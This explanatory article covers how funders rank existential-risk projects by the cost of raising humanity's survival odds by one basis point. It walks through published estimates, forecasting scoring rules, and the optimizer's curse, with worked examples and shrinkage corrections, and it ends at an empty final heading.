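# Ranking existential-risk projects by how much they raise the odds of survival

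## What it means to rank projects by survival probability

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Writers on the subject worry most about new technologies: nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and advanced artificial intelligence. Donors, foundations and research groups that spend money to lower these risks have to choose among proposals with little in common, such as a vaccine stockpile, a treaty campaign and a fellowship for young researchers. One way to choose is to guess how much each project would raise the probability that humanity survives, divide the project's cost by that guess, and sort the projects by the result, although nobody has ever checked such a guess against an outcome.

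### What counts as survival

According to *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002 for outcomes that would annihilate intelligent life from Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He later wrote of "premature" extinction. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Toby Ord shortened the idea to the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

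*Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) gives two reasons not to count only extinction. First, humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only because of the heat death of the universe, so only early extinction matters to a decision. Second, some outcomes that leave people alive would be about as bad. For example, a nuclear war could reduce the survivors to subsistence for good, a totalitarian regime could take permanent control of the world, or extreme climate change could permanently cut the number of people the Earth can support.

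"Survival" here therefore means avoiding an existential catastrophe, so a world can fail to survive in this sense while people are still alive in it. A project to prevent permanent dictatorship scores nothing with an evaluator who counts only extinction, but may score well with one who counts lost potential. Catastrophic risk is a separate term for the risk of a very large disaster short of extinction, and the death toll used to define it varies between studies.

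### The units and the sorted list

A project's survival gain is the probability of survival with the project minus the probability without it. Guesses for single projects usually come to a small fraction of one percent, so evaluators count in basis points. A basis point is one hundredth of a percentage point, or 0.01%. For smaller gains there is the microdoom, a one-in-a-million probability of existential catastrophe; a hundred microdooms make one basis point. Dividing a project's cost by its gain gives the cost per basis point, and the cheapest basis points go to the top of the list. With invented figures, a list might look like this:

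| Project | Cost | Survival gain | Cost per basis point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty campaign | $3 million | 0.5 basis points (50 microdooms) | $6 million |
| Vaccine stockpile | $20 million | 2 basis points (200 microdooms) | $10 million |
| Research fellowship | $500,000 | 0.01 basis points (1 microdoom) | $50 million |

The stockpile raises the probability of survival the most but ranks second, because the campaign, which raises it by half a basis point, costs less per basis point. A funder pays for projects from the top of the ranking down until the money runs out or the next basis point costs too much.

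A list like this treats all futures in which humanity survives as equally good. A formula in *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an essay from the research group Forethought, makes the omission exact. Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it. The subscript x stands for the project and b for a baseline in which the funder wastes the money. The project's value is then

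(P_x − P_b) × K_b + P_x × (K_x − K_b).

The bracket in the first term is the survival gain. The second term is the project's effect on the quality of a future that humanity reaches anyway, which a list sorted by survival gain leaves out. In the essay's example, a strong world government would cut the risk of extinction by bioterrorism from 1% to 0% but make all future civilisation 5% less valuable. If there is no other risk and a surviving future is worth 100, the government adds 1 through survival and takes away 5 through quality, so it makes the world worse overall. It would still rank near the top of the list because it raises the odds of survival by 100 basis points.

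The omission would do little harm if nearly all likely futures were either very good or close to worthless, because survival would then almost entirely determine how good the future is. Bostrom has suggested that the concept of existential risk is most useful in that case. The essay argues that this case is unlikely, since values, institutions and shares of power could settle permanently at many points between those extremes.

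### A difference between two worlds

A survival gain is the difference in the odds of survival between a world with the project and a world without it, and only one of those worlds ever happens. If the funder pays for the treaty campaign and humanity reaches the year 2100, it might have got there without the campaign. If a catastrophe comes instead, the campaign may still have made it less likely. Medical researchers face the same difficulty with a single patient, so they give a drug to many patients and withhold it from many others. Funders have no other worlds to compare, and even if they did, a project that raised the odds of survival by a full basis point would change the outcome in only one world in ten thousand.

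Ranking a project also means imagining the world without it, including what everyone else would have done. If a second donor would have paid for the campaign anyway, the first donor's gift helps only through what the second donor does with the money instead.

An exchange on a forum for effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, shows how quickly this gets difficult. In *How many EA 2021 $s would you trade off against a 0.01%* (2021), one respondent tried to value the whole community of roughly a hundred existential-risk researchers. He defined their value as the risk in a world without them minus the risk in ours, and used Ord's figure of about one in six for ours. For the world without them, he had only a feeling that he would be at least twice as worried about AI, and he was unsure about the other risks. He then asked how many of the researchers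 would have done the same work without EA money, and how much of their effect came from past rather than current work. His subtraction was correct, but it didn't give him a number for any single project.

### Absolute and relative reductions

A "10% reduction" in a risk of 20% can mean an absolute reduction, which takes the risk to 10%, or a relative reduction, which removes a tenth of the risk and leaves 18%. According to the blog post *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, the two readings differ by a factor of 1/r, where r is the baseline risk. That factor is five in this example and a thousand for a risk of one in a thousand. Survival gain is an absolute quantity. Relative risk reduction is often easier to judge, but an evaluator has to multiply it by the baseline risk to get the survival gain used in the ranking.

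How much a project raises the odds of survival depends on all the other risks as well as the baseline level of the risk it reduces. If a project lowers one risk from 1% to 0% and there are no other risks, the chance of survival rises from 99% to 100%, a gain of 100 basis points. If there are also other, independent risks that total 99%, humanity has to survive both those and the first risk. Its chance is then 0.99 × 0.01, or 0.99%, without the project and 1% with it, so the same project gains 1 basis point.

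The ratio of the two survival probabilities is the same in both cases, 1 divided by 0.99, an improvement of about 1%. If the risks are independent, the probability of survival is the product of the chances of getting past each one. A project that affects only one risk changes only one factor, and the others cancel in the ratio. Two people who disagree completely about AI can therefore agree on the ratio for an asteroid project, even though their figures in basis points may differ by a factor of a hundred. If a funder takes one project's basis-point figure from an optimist and the next project's from a pessimist, the ranking will partly reflect how optimistic each evaluator is.

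Ratios also have limits. The cancelling fails when risks are linked, as when a war would make the release of an engineered pathogen more likely. And a rise from 1% to 2% is the same ratio as a rise from 50% to 100%, though the second adds fifty times as much probability, so a funder who wants to know how much good the money does still needs the absolute increase.

Because the chances of surviving each risk are multiplied together, equal cuts in different risks are not equally useful. If one risk is 99% and another is 1%, cutting the larger by one percentage point doubles humanity's chances of survival, from 0.99% to 1.98%. Cutting the smaller by one point raises them only to 1%.

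How much a project raises the odds of survival also depends on the time span. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that advocates of reducing existential risk often use cumulative risk over the whole future where they should use the risk in each period, and often ignore the background risk that remains after a project succeeds. He thinks that correcting these and a third mistake, about population, puts the value of risk reduction well below the leading estimates. For example, suppose a project adds 100 basis points to the chance of surviving this century, and each of the following nine centuries carries a 20% risk that the project doesn't affect. The chance of surviving all ten centuries rises by about 13 basis points. An estimate that gives no time span could mean either number.

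### Order and level

Some of these errors matter less than they seem to, because choosing among projects requires only the ratios between their gains. *Soft Triangles for Expert Aggregation* (Kantor 2019) makes this point about defences against terrorism, where analysts also rely on expert guesses. The best allocation depends on ratios of risk to cost, so the estimates must be "either accurate, or all inflated by the same factor". If every gain in the table above is ten times too high, the true costs per basis point are $60 million, $100 million and $500 million, and the campaign still comes first. Misjudging a danger that none of the projects affects doesn't change the ranking either, because it multiplies every gain by the same factor.

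However, an error that adds the same amount to every estimate can change the ranking. Suppose the evaluators are unwilling to write down very small numbers and overestimate every project's effect by half a basis point. The fellowship then appears to cost about $1 million per basis point, compared with $3 million for the campaign and $8 million for the stockpile, so it moves from last place to first. The order also changes when the people judging AI projects exaggerate tenfold and the people judging pandemic projects do not.

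To compare measures against a single risk, Kantor suggests skipping the size of the risk and asking experts how much of it each measure removes. He notes that this doesn't work with several risks, because they need a common unit. Removing a tenth of a one-in-a-thousand risk reduces it by one basis point, while removing a tenth of a one-in-a-million risk reduces it by only a thousandth of a basis point.

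Other decisions depend on the absolute size of each project's gain. A funder with a bar of $30 million per basis point would accept both the campaign and the stockpile on the stated figures, but neither if the gains are ten times too high. Choosing between this work and, say, malaria prevention also requires knowing the absolute size. *How many EA 2021 $s would you trade off against a 0.01%* applies a bar to whole causes. Ord puts the risk from asteroids this century at about one in a million, which is a hundredth of a basis point. So if a funder will pay at most X for a basis point, removing the asteroid risk entirely is worth at most 1% of X, and the funder can rule out the cause if every realistic project costs far more. Climate change, at about one in a thousand, could justify up to ten times X. Ranking projects by their estimates also introduces an error called the optimizer's curse,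 in which the project with the highest estimate tends to turn out worse than estimated.

### How forecasters check probabilities

A forecasting question resolves when its answer becomes known and someone can score the forecasts. The usual first test is calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 30% of the events they give a 30% chance will happen.

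Good calibration does not prove skill. Paleka, Goel and colleagues illustrate this in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) with a conclave of 100 cardinals. A forecaster who gives each cardinal a 1% chance of becoming pope is perfectly calibrated but knows nothing about who is likely to win. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and 0.5% to each of the rest. Because one of the five front-runners wins, the 10% forecasts come true 20% of the time, and the better-informed forecaster looks badly calibrated.

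The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, reflects this difference. It is the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast of rain scores 0.09 (0.3 squared) if it rains and 0.49 (0.7 squared) if it stays dry. In the conclave example, the ignorant forecaster averages 0.0099 and the informed one about 0.0085.

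The score also rewards honesty, because a forecaster gets the best expected score only by stating the true probability. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) proves this by differentiating the expected score with respect to the stated probability. Stating a different probability worsens the expected score by the square of the difference.

Squaring the error is a problem for rare events. An error of one basis point worsens the average score by 0.00000001, which no realistic set of questions could detect. *The problem with the Brier score* (Jewson, 2018) considers an event with a true probability of 1 in 1,000 and compares forecasts of zero and 1 in 400. The forecast of zero gets the better average score, although it rules out something that does happen. Jewson wants to replace the Brier score with one based on likelihood, which gives the worst possible score to a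 forecast of zero if the event occurs. The Brier score would still rank a forecast of 1 in 1,000 above both on average, so it does favor the true probability, but the margins are tiny. In a mixed set of questions, differences on common events outweigh them. Paleka and colleagues calculate that a forecaster with perfect foresight about rare events can still lose to one who is clueless about them but somewhat better at questions with roughly even odds.

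The probabilities usually come from domain experts and from superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* notes that this record covers short time horizons. In 2022, the institute brought together 169 people from the two groups for a tournament on threats to humanity. When it published *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved, all of them short-run questions on topics such as AI benchmarks and renewable energy. Participants' accuracy on those 38 questions had almost no correlation with how large a risk they saw for the century.

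A question about how much a project raises the odds of survival can never be resolved, because it compares the world in which the funder paid for the project with the world in which the funder kept the money, and only one of them can be observed. The tournament's questions about extinction by 2100 will have an answer, although nobody would be left to record it if humanity went extinct.

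## How published estimates were produced

No outcome can show how much a project raised the odds of survival, but published estimates put the cost of raising those odds by one basis point (0.01 percentage points) at about $2 million to tens of billions of dollars. Much of the spread comes from authors guessing different things, such as the cost itself, the effect of a whole field, the shape of a curve, or the odds of success at each step of a plan.

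### Gut feeling about a pool of grants

In 2021 Linch, a researcher who posts under his first name, suggested paying between $100 million and $1 billion per basis point. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* (Nuño Sempere, 2026) describes Linch's method as "gut feeling on the pool of grants". Linch was comfortable paying $100 million and leaned towards $300 million if the grant was urgent. At $1 billion he leaned weakly against paying now, though he would still fund research and early work.

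He based the $100 million figure on a single project. Opinion on whether to fund it had moved from no to yes within a few years, without much new evidence, so he worked backwards from its price. For the higher figures, he allowed for his own enthusiasm about the project and for the money he expected to reach the field later. He declined to tell a reader which project he meant, so nobody else can repeat the calculation.

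Other people's guesses were fairly similar. SoGive, a group that advises donors, collected them from public comment threads. Zach Stein-Perlman guessed $25 million to $100 million, Simon Skade $154 million, and William Kiely about $100 million, though Kiely admitted to "writing the bottom line first". SoGive's median for the central guesses was $1 billion. The agreement is weak evidence, because people in a public thread can read each other's answers before giving their own. Sempere mentions an unpublished list of prices that Thomas Kwa produced by working backwards from Linch's estimate. In September 2022, Linch added a warning that his numbers were off-the-cuff and that he feared other people would rely on them too heavily.

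By then Linch had proposed a funder built around the price, in *.01% Fund* (2022). It would give $30,000 to $10 million in seed money to projects that could remove more than a basis point of risk if everything went well, at $100 million to $1 billion per basis point. Successful projects would move on to larger funders. For example, he took a risk of three percentage points and a project that removes about 5% of it, or 15 basis points.

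A project that would raise the odds of survival by 15 basis points "if everything went well" has an expected gain of 1.5 basis points if its chance of working is one in ten. A list that mixes best-case gains with expected gains will therefore rank long shots too high.

A commenter asked Linch to estimate how much each of some existing projects lowers the risk. He replied that he had no effectiveness model on hand for any of them. He said that most of the work so far had gone into building the movement and setting priorities, and that people working on AI mostly could not tell whether they were raising or lowering the risk. The fund would therefore have favored areas such as vaccine platforms, where applicants can name the route to catastrophe that their project blocks. Six months after publishing the idea, Linch had no plans to carry it out.

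### A share of a whole field's effect

Sempere starts from something bigger than a project. In work that SoGive commissioned some years ago and that he published in July 2026, he guesses how much the whole AI safety community has lowered existential risk, and divides the community's cost by that guess:

cost per basis point = (people × yearly cost per person × years worked) ÷ basis points removed.

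He gives each input a range.

| Input | Range |
|---|---|
| Risk the community has removed | 1 to 200 basis points |
| People in the community | 300 to 10,000 |
| Cost per person per year | $70,000 to $150,000 |
| Average career so far | 3 to 7 years |

For example, employing 1,000 people at $100,000 a year for five years costs $500 million. If they removed 20 basis points of existential risk, each basis point would cost $25 million. Sempere's estimate runs from $1.8 million to $1.25 billion per basis point. Combining the most favorable ends of all four ranges would give $315,000, and combining the least favorable would give $10.5 billion. Sempere's range is narrower because values drawn at random from the four ranges are seldom all extreme at once.

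A researcher could look up salaries and career lengths, but the risk removed, which has the widest range, is a guess. Sempere reasoned that the effect was not completely insignificant but definitely below 5%, and chose 2% as a reasonable upper bound. The method therefore still relies on intuition, though about a quantity large enough for him to picture.

The average of his results depends on whether it is taken over dollars per basis point or basis points per dollar. The median is $26.7 million per basis point, but the mean is about $94 billion, some 75 times the top of his stated range, because a few draws with almost no risk reduction produce enormous costs. Averaging basis points per million dollars instead gives 0.136, or $7.4 million per basis point. The $7.4 million figure is the right one for a funder with a fixed sum to spend, since the expected reduction is the sum multiplied by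 the average number of basis points per dollar. It makes the field look more than three times as cost-effective as the median does.

Dividing a total effect by the number of workers gives the average worker's effect, but a new donation pays for an additional worker, who may add less than the average if the best people and ideas came first. A reader of *Expected impact of a career in AI safety*, a similar estimate from 2022, complained that it didn't explicitly mention marginal effects. Sempere thinks that MATS, a program that trains AI safety researchers, does at least as well as the field's average because it selects and mentors its people carefully. This is plausible, but he gives no measurement to support it.

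SoGive added its own doubts to the piece. It suspects that the community is smaller than Sempere assumes, has done more good, and has members with much shorter careers, all of which would lower the cost of a basis point. It also suspects that each person costs more, which would raise it. Sempere's more basic worry is that the community may have done harm overall. He notes that the rationality community, a movement that overlaps with AI safety, was involved in the creation of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. His range for the risk removed starts at 1 basis point, so it excludes this possibility.

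### A curve of diminishing returns

The microdooms model, a set of short calculations from 2023, directly estimates how much risk one more worker would avert. Its main version assumes that the benefit of extra workers is logarithmic, so each doubling of the workforce removes about the same amount of risk. The inputs are a current workforce of 350, an ideal workforce of 100,000, and a 20-percentage-point reduction in risk at the ideal size. The published estimate is 49 microdooms averted per additional career, or about half a basis point.

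The inputs do reproduce that answer. If one worker achieves nothing and 100,000 achieve the full 20 points, then N workers achieve

R(N) = 20% × ln N ÷ ln 100,000.

The 351st worker adds 20% × ln(351/350) ÷ ln 100,000, or 49.6 microdooms. Replacing N with N + 1, so that the curve starts at zero workers, gives 49.4 microdooms.

On this curve the 350 people already at work have achieved about half of the 20 points. Somebody who guesses "20 points" might easily mean something else, namely what the field could still add by growing from 350 to 100,000. The curve then starts at 350, and the next worker adds

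20% × ln(351/350) ÷ ln(100,000/350),

which is 101 microdooms. The guess and the headcounts are the same, and the answer has doubled. If a career costs $1 million, a basis point costs about $2 million on the first curve and $1 million on the second.

The size of the present workforce matters even more. *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* puts the number in technical AI safety at 125 to 1,848, with 90% confidence. On the curve that starts from zero, the next career is worth 137 microdooms at the bottom of that range and 9 at the top. Headcount is the only input here that someone could count directly, though it would take patience.

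The same 2023 work has two other versions. In one, growth from 350 to 10,000 people reduces risk linearly by 10 percentage points, and each career averts 10 microdooms. In the other, the current 350 people have already reduced risk by 10 points, and a tenth of them accounted for 90% of that reduction. The median worker averts 31 microdooms and the mean is 286, which is higher than for a worker at the 90th percentile. The assumed 10 points are five times the most that Sempere allows for the whole community. The model came with a warning that it was extremely naive and assumed an existential risk from AI above 20%.

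The choice of curve can affect whether an AI career ranks above or below a vaccine stockpile whose gain was estimated by another method, but it would not change how AI careers rank against each other.

### Multiplying the steps

Sempere avoided estimating one researcher's effect because he would have had to multiply the chance that the researcher's agenda is sound by the chance that it averts a catastrophe, and he found the second number too small to think about clearly. Laura Duffy of the research group Rethink Priorities did multiply such steps in 2023, for twelve hypothetical projects costing $100 million each. She wanted to see how existential-risk work compares with malaria nets and animal welfare if donors count only the next few generations. Her chain amounts to

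expected gain = P(effect) × [P(good) × G − P(bad) × H],

where P(good) and P(bad) are the chances that an effect, if there is one, lowers or raises the risk. G is the number of basis points a success removes and H the number a failure adds.

In her most cautious scenario, the project has a 20% chance of having any effect and a 55% chance that the effect is good. A success reduces existential risk by 0.5 to 5 basis points per billion dollars. After she subtracts the backfires, the net reduction is about 0.15 basis points per billion, or $6.7 billion per basis point. If both chances are 90% and the backfires are somewhat smaller, successes of the same size give a net reduction of 1.6 basis points per billion, or about $625 million per basis point. Most of that tenfold difference comes from the odds alone, and nobody has a record of past projects to estimate them from.

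Duffy also graded her scenarios by plausibility. The most cost-effective one that she did not call implausible removes 7.2 basis points of risk per billion dollars, or $139 million per basis point. Sempere's median estimate for the AI safety field is one-fifth of that cost. His estimate is therefore outside the range she considers plausible, though they write for much the same readers. Her grades are not an independent check on his estimate, because she based them partly on earlier estimates by people in the field.

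Some chains of estimates include a measurable quantity. *Longterm cost-effectiveness of Founders Pledge's Climate Change Fund* multiplies the tonnes of greenhouse gas that the fund removes per dollar by the risk removed per tonne. It assumes an existential risk from climate change of 1 basis point and emissions of 3.76 trillion tonnes from 2020 to 2100, which gives 0.273 basis points per trillion tonnes. At the stated 2,000 tonnes per dollar, the fund pays about $1.8 billion per basis point, and its cost-effectiveness is about a third of the bar for existential-risk work.

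That verdict is fragile. The rate of 2,000 tonnes per dollar is surely too generous, since less than $2 billion would then remove every tonne in the model. A realistic rate would put the fund further below the bar. But the risk estimate may be too low. Toby Ord's figure for climate change is one in a thousand, ten times higher, and would put the fund at about three times the bar.

People also make mistakes when they copy the results of a chain. In 2023 Rethink Priorities released an interactive model that feeds 150,000 random draws through steps like Duffy's. Sempere reports that the default settings for a very large AI project give a 0.6% reduction in existential risk for $8 billion to $20 billion, "or 1 basis point for $1.6M to $4M". But a reduction of 0.6 percentage points is 60 basis points, so each basis point costs $133 million to $333 million. For the cost to be $1.6 million to $4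 million, the project would have to reduce risk by 5,000 basis points, or 50 percentage points.

Sempere worked out the 0.6% in a comment under the model's announcement. He started from the default 2.7% chance that the project has any effect, which he rounded to 3%. Another reader pointed out that he had left out the cases where the project backfires, which by default are 30% of the cases where it has any effect. So even the corrected price is probably too low. Derek Shiller, who wrote the announcement, told readers to put "very little trust in the default parameters". His team had wanted to base the defaults on the best evidence and expert opinion, but could not agree on what they should be.

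### What a price per basis point is for

Sempere looked for a price for reducing existential risk that funders should always accept, and another that they should always refuse. To estimate the first, he puts the money available for reducing existential risk at $3 billion to $15 billion, and the risk over roughly the next century at 7% to 30%. He argues that it would be a fine outcome if the community spent all its money and removed all the risk, so funders should be eager to pay that rate, about $5.4 million per basis point. The figure depends on the funders' wealth as well as the size of the risk, so if the money doubles, the price they should be eager to pay also doubles.

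For the bad price, Sempere imagines the largest effort that humanity could plausibly organize against a threat such as misaligned AI. Between 10 and 100 million people work for 5 to 50 years at $20,000 to $200,000 a year and reduce the risk of catastrophe from 100% to zero. That costs about $3 billion per basis point, and he would reject anything more expensive. He concedes that a limit on what humanity can spend doesn't logically bind a small donor, but he takes a higher price as a sign of gross inefficiency. The $5.4 million figure is a mean, while the $3 billion is close to a median, for which the matching mean is $6.6 billion. The two figures differ by a factor of more than 500, and most of the published estimates fall between them, where a funder can't use the thresholds to decide.

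One view is that people have confused three questions when putting a price on existential risk. Removing one basis point of extinction risk saves, on average, 0.01% of 8 billion people, or 800,000 lives. If each person has 40 years left, that is 32 million years of life.

| Question | Calculation | Price per basis point |
|---|---|---|
| What are the lives worth? | 800,000 lives × 40 years × $50,000 a year | $1.6 trillion |
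| What would it cost to save as many lives through global health charities? | 800,000 lives × $5,000 | $4 billion |
| How cheaply can a donor buy a basis point? | Cost of the best projects on offer ÷ basis points they remove | Depends on the projects |

The value of the lives affects how much a society should be willing to give up. The economist Charles Jones examines that question for AI, using people's response to Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of around 0.3%, as a guide. The global health price helps a donor choose between malaria nets and existential risk, but a donor who has already chosen existential risk needs to know what the available projects cost. Sempere compares this to buying headphones. He thinks a good pair is worth at least $6,000 to him, but he wouldn't pay that because excellent ones cost less than $500.

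His own estimates vary widely with the question being answered. In 2021 he valued a basis point at more than $70 billion, using the prices of ordinary charities. The price at which he now wants funders to buy eagerly is about 13,000 times lower. SoGive's table includes one of his early estimates, $99 billion, alongside Linch's, so its medians combine answers to different questions. All of these calculations also change enormously if future people count. SoGive found that a price based on the cost of saving a life could be anywhere from £4 billion to £2.5 × 10^55, while all the money in the world comes to perhaps £10^14.

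The best-known high figure comes from Open Philanthropy, a large foundation since renamed Coefficient Giving. In a podcast interview, its researcher Ajeya Cotra mentioned a value of $200 trillion per world saved, or $20 billion per basis point of risk reduction. According to a note in Sempere's piece, the foundation wanted a threshold that would beat global health spending. A commenter on SoGive's post adds that Cotra was discussing research into faster responses to new pathogens, and that the foundation meant the estimate to be conservative. A donor who agrees that reducing risk by a basis point for $20 billion beats spending the same amount on malaria nets can still refuse to pay that much, because another project may offer the same reduction for a hundredth of the price.

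### Whether to put a number on it at all

In *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?* (September 2025), Michaël Trazzi asked for public estimates of how much a $10 million gift to a particular AI safety charity would lower the risk of extinction from AI by 2035. He thought even a rough range, such as 0.01% to 0.1%, would help donors. Michael Dickens replied that nobody could produce such figures for AI safety with anything close to the rigor of GiveWell, which recommends global health charities largely on the strength of controlled trials. Rough estimates were possible, he said, but they would require making up some inputs, readers would disagree about those inputs, and changing them would radically change the results. He still thought people should make more of these estimates.

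Claire Zabel, who worked on AI safety at Open Philanthropy and had earlier worked at GiveWell, objected that the estimates would not stay useful for long. Research areas go in and out of fashion within a few years, and a group that works with one political party may lose most of its value after an election. She said that one study GiveWell relies on took eight years, which is longer than most of the AI safety field has existed, so a ranking of AI projects could be out of date before anyone finished checking it.

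Published estimates can also look more precise than they are. "49 microdooms" looks accurate to two digits, but moving the start of the curve doubles it. Putting a range on every input doesn't fully solve this, because somebody has to choose the range. Shiller warns that a distribution can give "a false sense of confidence" when a modeller who doesn't know the right one has chosen it somewhat arbitrarily. When his team's model allowed for a long future, even 150,000 draws were too few to determine whether the average value of a risk-reduction project was positive or negative.

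When Sempere published his thresholds in 2026, he wrote that he could no longer produce such work because he had lost the "youthful innocence" to think it worth the effort, given how funding institutions behave. He complained that funders might not use the numbers, but he did not withdraw them.

The usual reply is that funders are guessing anyway. Sempere notes that evaluators who rely on expert intuition apply an unstated bar. For example, if a funder's bar is $100 million per basis point and it pays $2 million for a fellowship, it has in effect judged that the fellowship reduces existential risk by at least 0.02 basis points, or 2 microdooms. Linch gave a similar answer to people who feared that his fund would attract inflated models. He said people exaggerate in verbal arguments too, but so vaguely that nobody can show they are wrong.

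The reply is right that leaving out the number does not remove the judgment. But the grant implies only a minimum for that number, and only if the funder has a bar. To prefer one project to another, a funder needs to believe only that it does more good per dollar, which is a much weaker claim than an estimate of 49 microdooms. The argument also doesn't show that people judge better when they write a number down. The strongest reason to write one down is that readers can check it. They could find the error in Sempere's restatement and the missing backfires because he had published his figures, but they could not check Linch's unnamed project this way.

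Some funders use estimates, mostly in private. In the replies to Trazzi, an adviser at Longview Philanthropy said that Longview uses them to advise donors who give more than $100,000 a year to AI safety. Austin, of the funding platform Manifund, thought that large funders had little reason to publish theirs, because they would get their money either way and publishing would expose them to criticism. He expected Manifund to publish some rudimentary results soon. By April 2026 it had published one analysis, of YouTube channels about AI safety, and had no others in preparation. Rethink Priorities has started a fund that uses a model to help divide money among causes. The model scores whole funds by the marginal cost-effectiveness of the work they support.

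Neel Nanda, another participant in the 2025 discussion, agreed that a single table for everyone would fail because donors disagree about fundamentals. He suggested stating a set of assumptions first, then estimating what an extra million dollars would do under those assumptions. A donor who expects advanced AI within five years and one who expects it in fifty would get separate rankings, and a project near the top of both would be a safer choice than a project that leads only one.

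## Why the highest estimate is usually too high

Published estimates of what it costs to raise the odds of survival by one basis point differ by a factor of thousands, and a funder who ranks projects by cost picks those with the lowest estimates. Those estimates are probably too optimistic, even if estimates in general are too low as often as they are too high. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this problem its name.

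### How sorting favors lucky errors

An estimate is the true value plus an error. A project can rank first because it is good, because the evaluator overestimated it, or both, so the projects at the top of a list are more likely than the others to be overestimated. Similarly, the best mark in a class often goes to a good student who also had a good day, and that student's next mark will probably be lower.

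Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, gives a short proof. Let "top" be the project with the highest estimate and "best" the project with the highest true value. Write E for an estimate and T for a true value. Then

E(top) − T(top) ≥ E(top) − T(best) ≥ E(best) − T(best).

The left inequality holds because the best project has the highest true value, and the right inequality holds because the chosen project has the highest estimate. If the estimates are right on average, the last difference averages zero, so the first difference averages zero or more. The first difference is how much the funder overestimates the chosen project, and it averages exactly zero only if the best project always gets the highest estimate.

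The overestimate grows with the length of the list. In an example from Smith and Winkler, all the options are equally good and the errors follow a normal, bell-shaped curve. The top estimate is too high by 0.85 standard deviations of the error with three options, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten. (The standard deviation measures how widely numbers spread around their average.)

The overestimate shrinks when the options differ more in true value, because errors then change their order less often. It shrinks more slowly than Smith and Winkler first thought. For three options spaced one standard deviation apart, they originally reported an overestimate of 0.22, but in a 2007 correction they raised it to 0.54 to fix a mistake in their simulation.

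Errors inflate the highest estimate less when the estimates share them. Suppose two options are equally good and each estimate is as likely to be too high as too low. If the errors are independent, the highest estimate is too high three times out of four. If the errors always match, it is too high only half the time. The highest estimate on a list of AI projects is therefore less inflated when all the projects use the same baseline risk than when each uses a separate guess, though the whole list may be too high or too low.

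Auctions have a similar problem, the winner's curse, in which the bidder who most overestimates a prize tends to win it. *Decision System Engineering* (2026), citing a review of the subject, reports that the winning bid averaged $10.01 in classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00. It also reports that groups of three or four bidders earned part of the profit predicted by theory, while groups of six or seven lost money. Nobody can measure a survival gain directly, but Ben-Haim's proof applies to any set of estimates that are right on average, as long as somebody picks the highest. The winner's curse can also affect funders. If ten funders assess the same proposal separately and any of them can pay for it, the one that pays is likely to be one that overestimates it.

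### Pulling estimates towards the average

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with what the funder would have expected of such a project beforehand, which statisticians call a prior. If the true values and the errors both follow normal curves, the correction is

corrected estimate = average + k × (estimate − average),

k = true variance ÷ (true variance + error variance).

The variance is the square of the standard deviation. If the errors are tiny, k is close to 1 and the estimate hardly moves. If the errors are much larger than the real differences between projects, k is close to 0 and every project's estimate ends up near the average. Statisticians call this adjustment toward the average "shrinkage".

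Survival gains probably differ by multiples, so it makes sense to measure them in powers of ten. Suppose a funder has twenty projects whose true gains per dollar have a standard deviation of 0.5 powers of ten. About two-thirds of them are then within a factor of three of the typical project. One rater estimates all twenty, with errors that have a standard deviation of 1, so about a third of the estimates are wrong by more than a factor of ten. The correction factor is

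k = 0.5² ÷ (0.5² + 1²) = 0.25 ÷ 1.25 = 0.2.

The estimates have a standard deviation of √1.25, or 1.118. The highest of twenty draws from a normal curve is on average 1.867 standard deviations above the middle. The top estimate is therefore 2.09 powers of ten above the typical project, or about 122 times as high. Multiplying 2.09 by 0.2 gives 0.42, so the top-ranked project is really about 2.6 times as good as the typical one. The rater has overstated its value by a factor of about 47. With a perfect ranking, the top project would be about 8.6 times as good as the typical one.

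| Place in the ranking | Estimated gain (typical project = 1) | Likely true gain | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 122 | 2.6 | 47 times too high |
| 2nd | 37 | 2.1 | 18 times too high |
| 3rd | 18 | 1.8 | 10 times too high |
| 20th | 0.008 | 0.4 | 47 times too low |

The first project's estimate is almost seven times the third's, but the first project is probably about one and a half times as good. A funder who split the money among the top three would still expect far too much from them.

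If the typical project costs $300 million per basis point, the top one appears to cost about $2.5 million but really costs about $115 million. A funder willing to pay up to $50 million per basis point would accept it by mistake. The $115 million figure uses the median gain, so the true gain is as likely to be higher as lower. Because the gain can exceed the median by much more than it can fall short, the expected gain is about 1.7 times the median. Using the expected gain lowers the cost to about $67 million per basis point, which is still above the funder's limit.

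Both standard deviations in this example are invented. If the errors had a standard deviation of 0.5, the same as the true differences, the rater would overstate the top-ranked project by a factor of only 4.6. If the errors had a standard deviation of 2, the top-ranked project would be just 1.7 times as good as the typical one, and ranking would be little better than choosing at random. The result also depends on the shape of the curves. If a few projects are thousands of times better than the rest, a very high estimate is more likely to be real, and the formula shrinks it too much. Experiments give some idea of how large people's errors are on questions with known answers, but nobody has measured either standard deviation for survival gains.

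If all the errors are equally large, shrinkage does not change the order of the list, because it multiplies every distance from the average by the same k. In *Valuing Winners*, Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) distinguish picking the right winner from predicting how well it will do. In their simulations of experiments comparing several treatments, uncorrected averages were best for picking the winner. Unless the treatments differed greatly, the best way to predict its performance was to pick the winner with one part of the data and measure it with the rest. In the twenty-project example, shrinkage lowers the funder's estimate for the top-ranked project by a factor of 47, but it does not reduce the factor of 3.3 between that project and the one that is actually best. Closing that gap requires better estimates, for instance from several raters.

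### Why less-studied projects rise to the top

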